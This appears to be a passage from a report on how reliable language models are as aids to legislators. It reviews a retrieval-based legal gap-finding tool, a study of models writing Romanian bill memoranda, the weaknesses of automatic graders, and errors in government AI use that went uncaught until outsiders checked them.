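Lawmakers also need to know which laws are missing. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Large Language Models* (Akbar, Uddin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built to help them find gaps in the law on cyberattacks against connected and self-driving vehicles. A lawyer on the team searched every state's code for six terms, including "data breach", "ransomware" and "trade secrets". The results, together with federal and international texts, came to 1,795 documents. The tool retrieves relevant text from these documents, and GPT-3.5 uses it to write answers.

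The researchers built one version that searches the whole collection at once and another that searches each state named in the question, then combines the results. When they asked for a comparison of Florida's digital crime law with those of its neighbours, the first version picked the wrong states and the second picked the right ones.

Lawyers and engineers wrote 59 questions with reference answers. One question was who might be liable if someone stole a passenger's credit card details through a self-driving car. Akbar and colleagues compared the tool with commercial chatbots on some of these questions, using automatic measures of how closely each answer matched the reference answer. Higher scores are better on all the measures, three of which appear here.

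| System | AlignScore | BERTScore (F1) | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with the legal texts | 0.732 | 0.870 | 0.373 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.293 |
| Claude | 0.666 | 0.867 | 0.257 |
| Gemini | 0.662 | 0.841 | 0.300 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 0.647 | 0.850 | 0.251 |

The tool came first on every measure in the table, but these scores are weak evidence that its legal answers were right. No lawyer graded the answers as right or wrong. ROUGE-L counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore compares the meanings of individual words. "The state requires notice" and "the state does not require notice" would score as very similar on both, although one must be false. AlignScore is more useful because it is designed to detect contradictions, but on that measure the tool scored only 0.022 higher than GPT-4o.

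The researchers published a sample answer to the question of whether any states had passed legislation on cybersecurity for autonomous vehicles. The tool answered that several had and gave two examples. The first, a Colorado section, orders a study of self-driving vehicles and their risks, by the tool's own description. The second, a Maryland provision, requires insurance companies to report cybersecurity incidents and has nothing to do with vehicles. A legislator who read only the opening "yes" might conclude that other states had already dealt with the risk.

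The tool can also miss relevant law. When asked whether California had passed any law that refers to a certain federal cybersecurity rule, it replied that it could not find any information. This did no harm because the reference answer was "None", but the tool would presumably give the same reply if a relevant law existed outside its collection. The lawyer's search terms could easily miss general law on negligence or defective products, which might determine who pays after an attack on a car.

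Akbar and colleagues warn that inaccurate output from models without access to recent law "can misidentify legislative gaps" and complicate the work of lawmakers and lawyers. The Maryland example shows that this warning applies to their tool as well. They also acknowledge that the tool can't compare answers across legislatures, which they consider essential for finding gaps accurately. They still see the tool as a strong starting point and were preparing to launch it for public use.

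### The official reasons for Romanian bills

When Romanian legislators propose a law, they attach an explanatory memorandum that sets out why the country needs it, which usually means explaining what is wrong with the existing law. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) tested whether models could reconstruct this reasoning. They gave six models a description of each of 15 proposals, including the articles it would change, and asked for the most likely memorandum in Romanian. Each model wrote five versions per proposal, 450 in total.

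Another language model compared the model-written memoranda with the real ones and scored them from 1 to 5. Closeness is its overall judgment of similarity. Coverage is how many of the official arguments a model reproduced, and factual alignment is how well details such as dates, statistics and article numbers matched.

| Model | Closeness | Coverage | Factual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
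| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The models did best on routine bills, such as those that bring an EU directive into Romanian law, where the average closeness was 4.53. They did worst on bills with particular local motives, such as a proposal to set aside money for one religious institution, which averaged 3.93. Without information about the politics behind these bills, the models wrote believable reasons based on general patterns. Lucau and Voicu call this confabulation and consider it a bigger risk for legislators than a model's political bias.

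Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest difference between coverage and factual alignment. It identified the right kinds of argument but filled them in with made-up article numbers, wrong dates and incorrect references to institutions. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because a staff member who sees the right structure and vocabulary may stop checking. They did not test this on real staff, but suggest doing so in future work.

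There is some reason to doubt the scores. The grader never gave less than 3, and the average and spread of Claude Haiku's closeness scores imply that almost all of them were 4s or 5s. The grader also tended to prefer longer answers, and the three leading models wrote roughly twice as much as the others. The reference texts are limited too, because a memorandum contains the reasons that politicians chose to publish. A model could score well by reproducing a weak argument, so a legislator would learn little from the score about whether current law already solved the problem.

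### How errors survive review

Lucau and Voicu attribute the risk to limitations in three participants. The legislator has too little time to check the advice. The model has seen little text about Romanian politics. The grader can recognise a well-built argument but does not know the subject well enough to catch a false detail. An invented article number is therefore more likely to get past the grader and then to influence a legislator who trusts the result.

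An automatic grader can make a briefing less reliable if staff check only the statements it flags, when they would otherwise have checked them all. In an invented example, a briefing contains 100 statements about the law, ten of them false. The grader flags five of the false ones, and a careful staff member catches four in five of the false statements they check. If the staff member checks all 100 without the grader, two false statements remain. If they check only the flagged statements, six remain, because the grader passed five and the staff member misses one. If the office deletes the flagged statements and the staff member checks all the rest, one remains.

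Other evidence gives some support to the point about graders. In the Polish examination, GPT-4o gave 85 out of 100 to a paper that the official examiners gave 8. But a lack of knowledge does not fully explain what happened in Australia, because the department works with the social security statutes that Deloitte cited, and its staff could have looked up sections 42UC to 42UO. The emails suggest that nobody was assigned to do so before publication.

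On July 1, 2025, three days before the final report was due, a department official sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues". Nine of the twelve items were broken links in footnotes, and the rest concerned page numbers. Six of the links had a stray space in the address, a common typing error, and the other three led to missing pages. These sources may all have been real, but a missing page can also mean that a source never existed, and the official treated it as a formatting issue. The department gave itself until the end of the next day to send further comments.

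Even in the later check, most of the checkers' notes concern whether a source existed and whether the names and dates were right. Such checks would expose invented sources but not sources whose content was misstated.

In New York, the correct answers were already on government websites. The city's human rights lawyers could have written a set of questions about vouchers and run them before the launch. The auditors recommended structured tests of this kind, and the technology office replied that it already did them. Its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which the auditors found was not detailed enough to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate answers.

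The people who caught these errors already knew the law. Rosalind Black, the housing director of a legal aid group, tried the chatbot after The Markup contacted her and found more false answers about tenants' rights. A business owner reported mistakes to the head of a restaurant association. Rudge recognised that the sources in Deloitte's report did not belong to his field's literature. All of them could check the text because a government had put it online. Outsiders like these do not see a minister's private briefing, and they did not see the verdicts that SweetREX gave HUD's staff. Australia's Finance Department told the Senate that it had learned of Deloitte's errors from the news.
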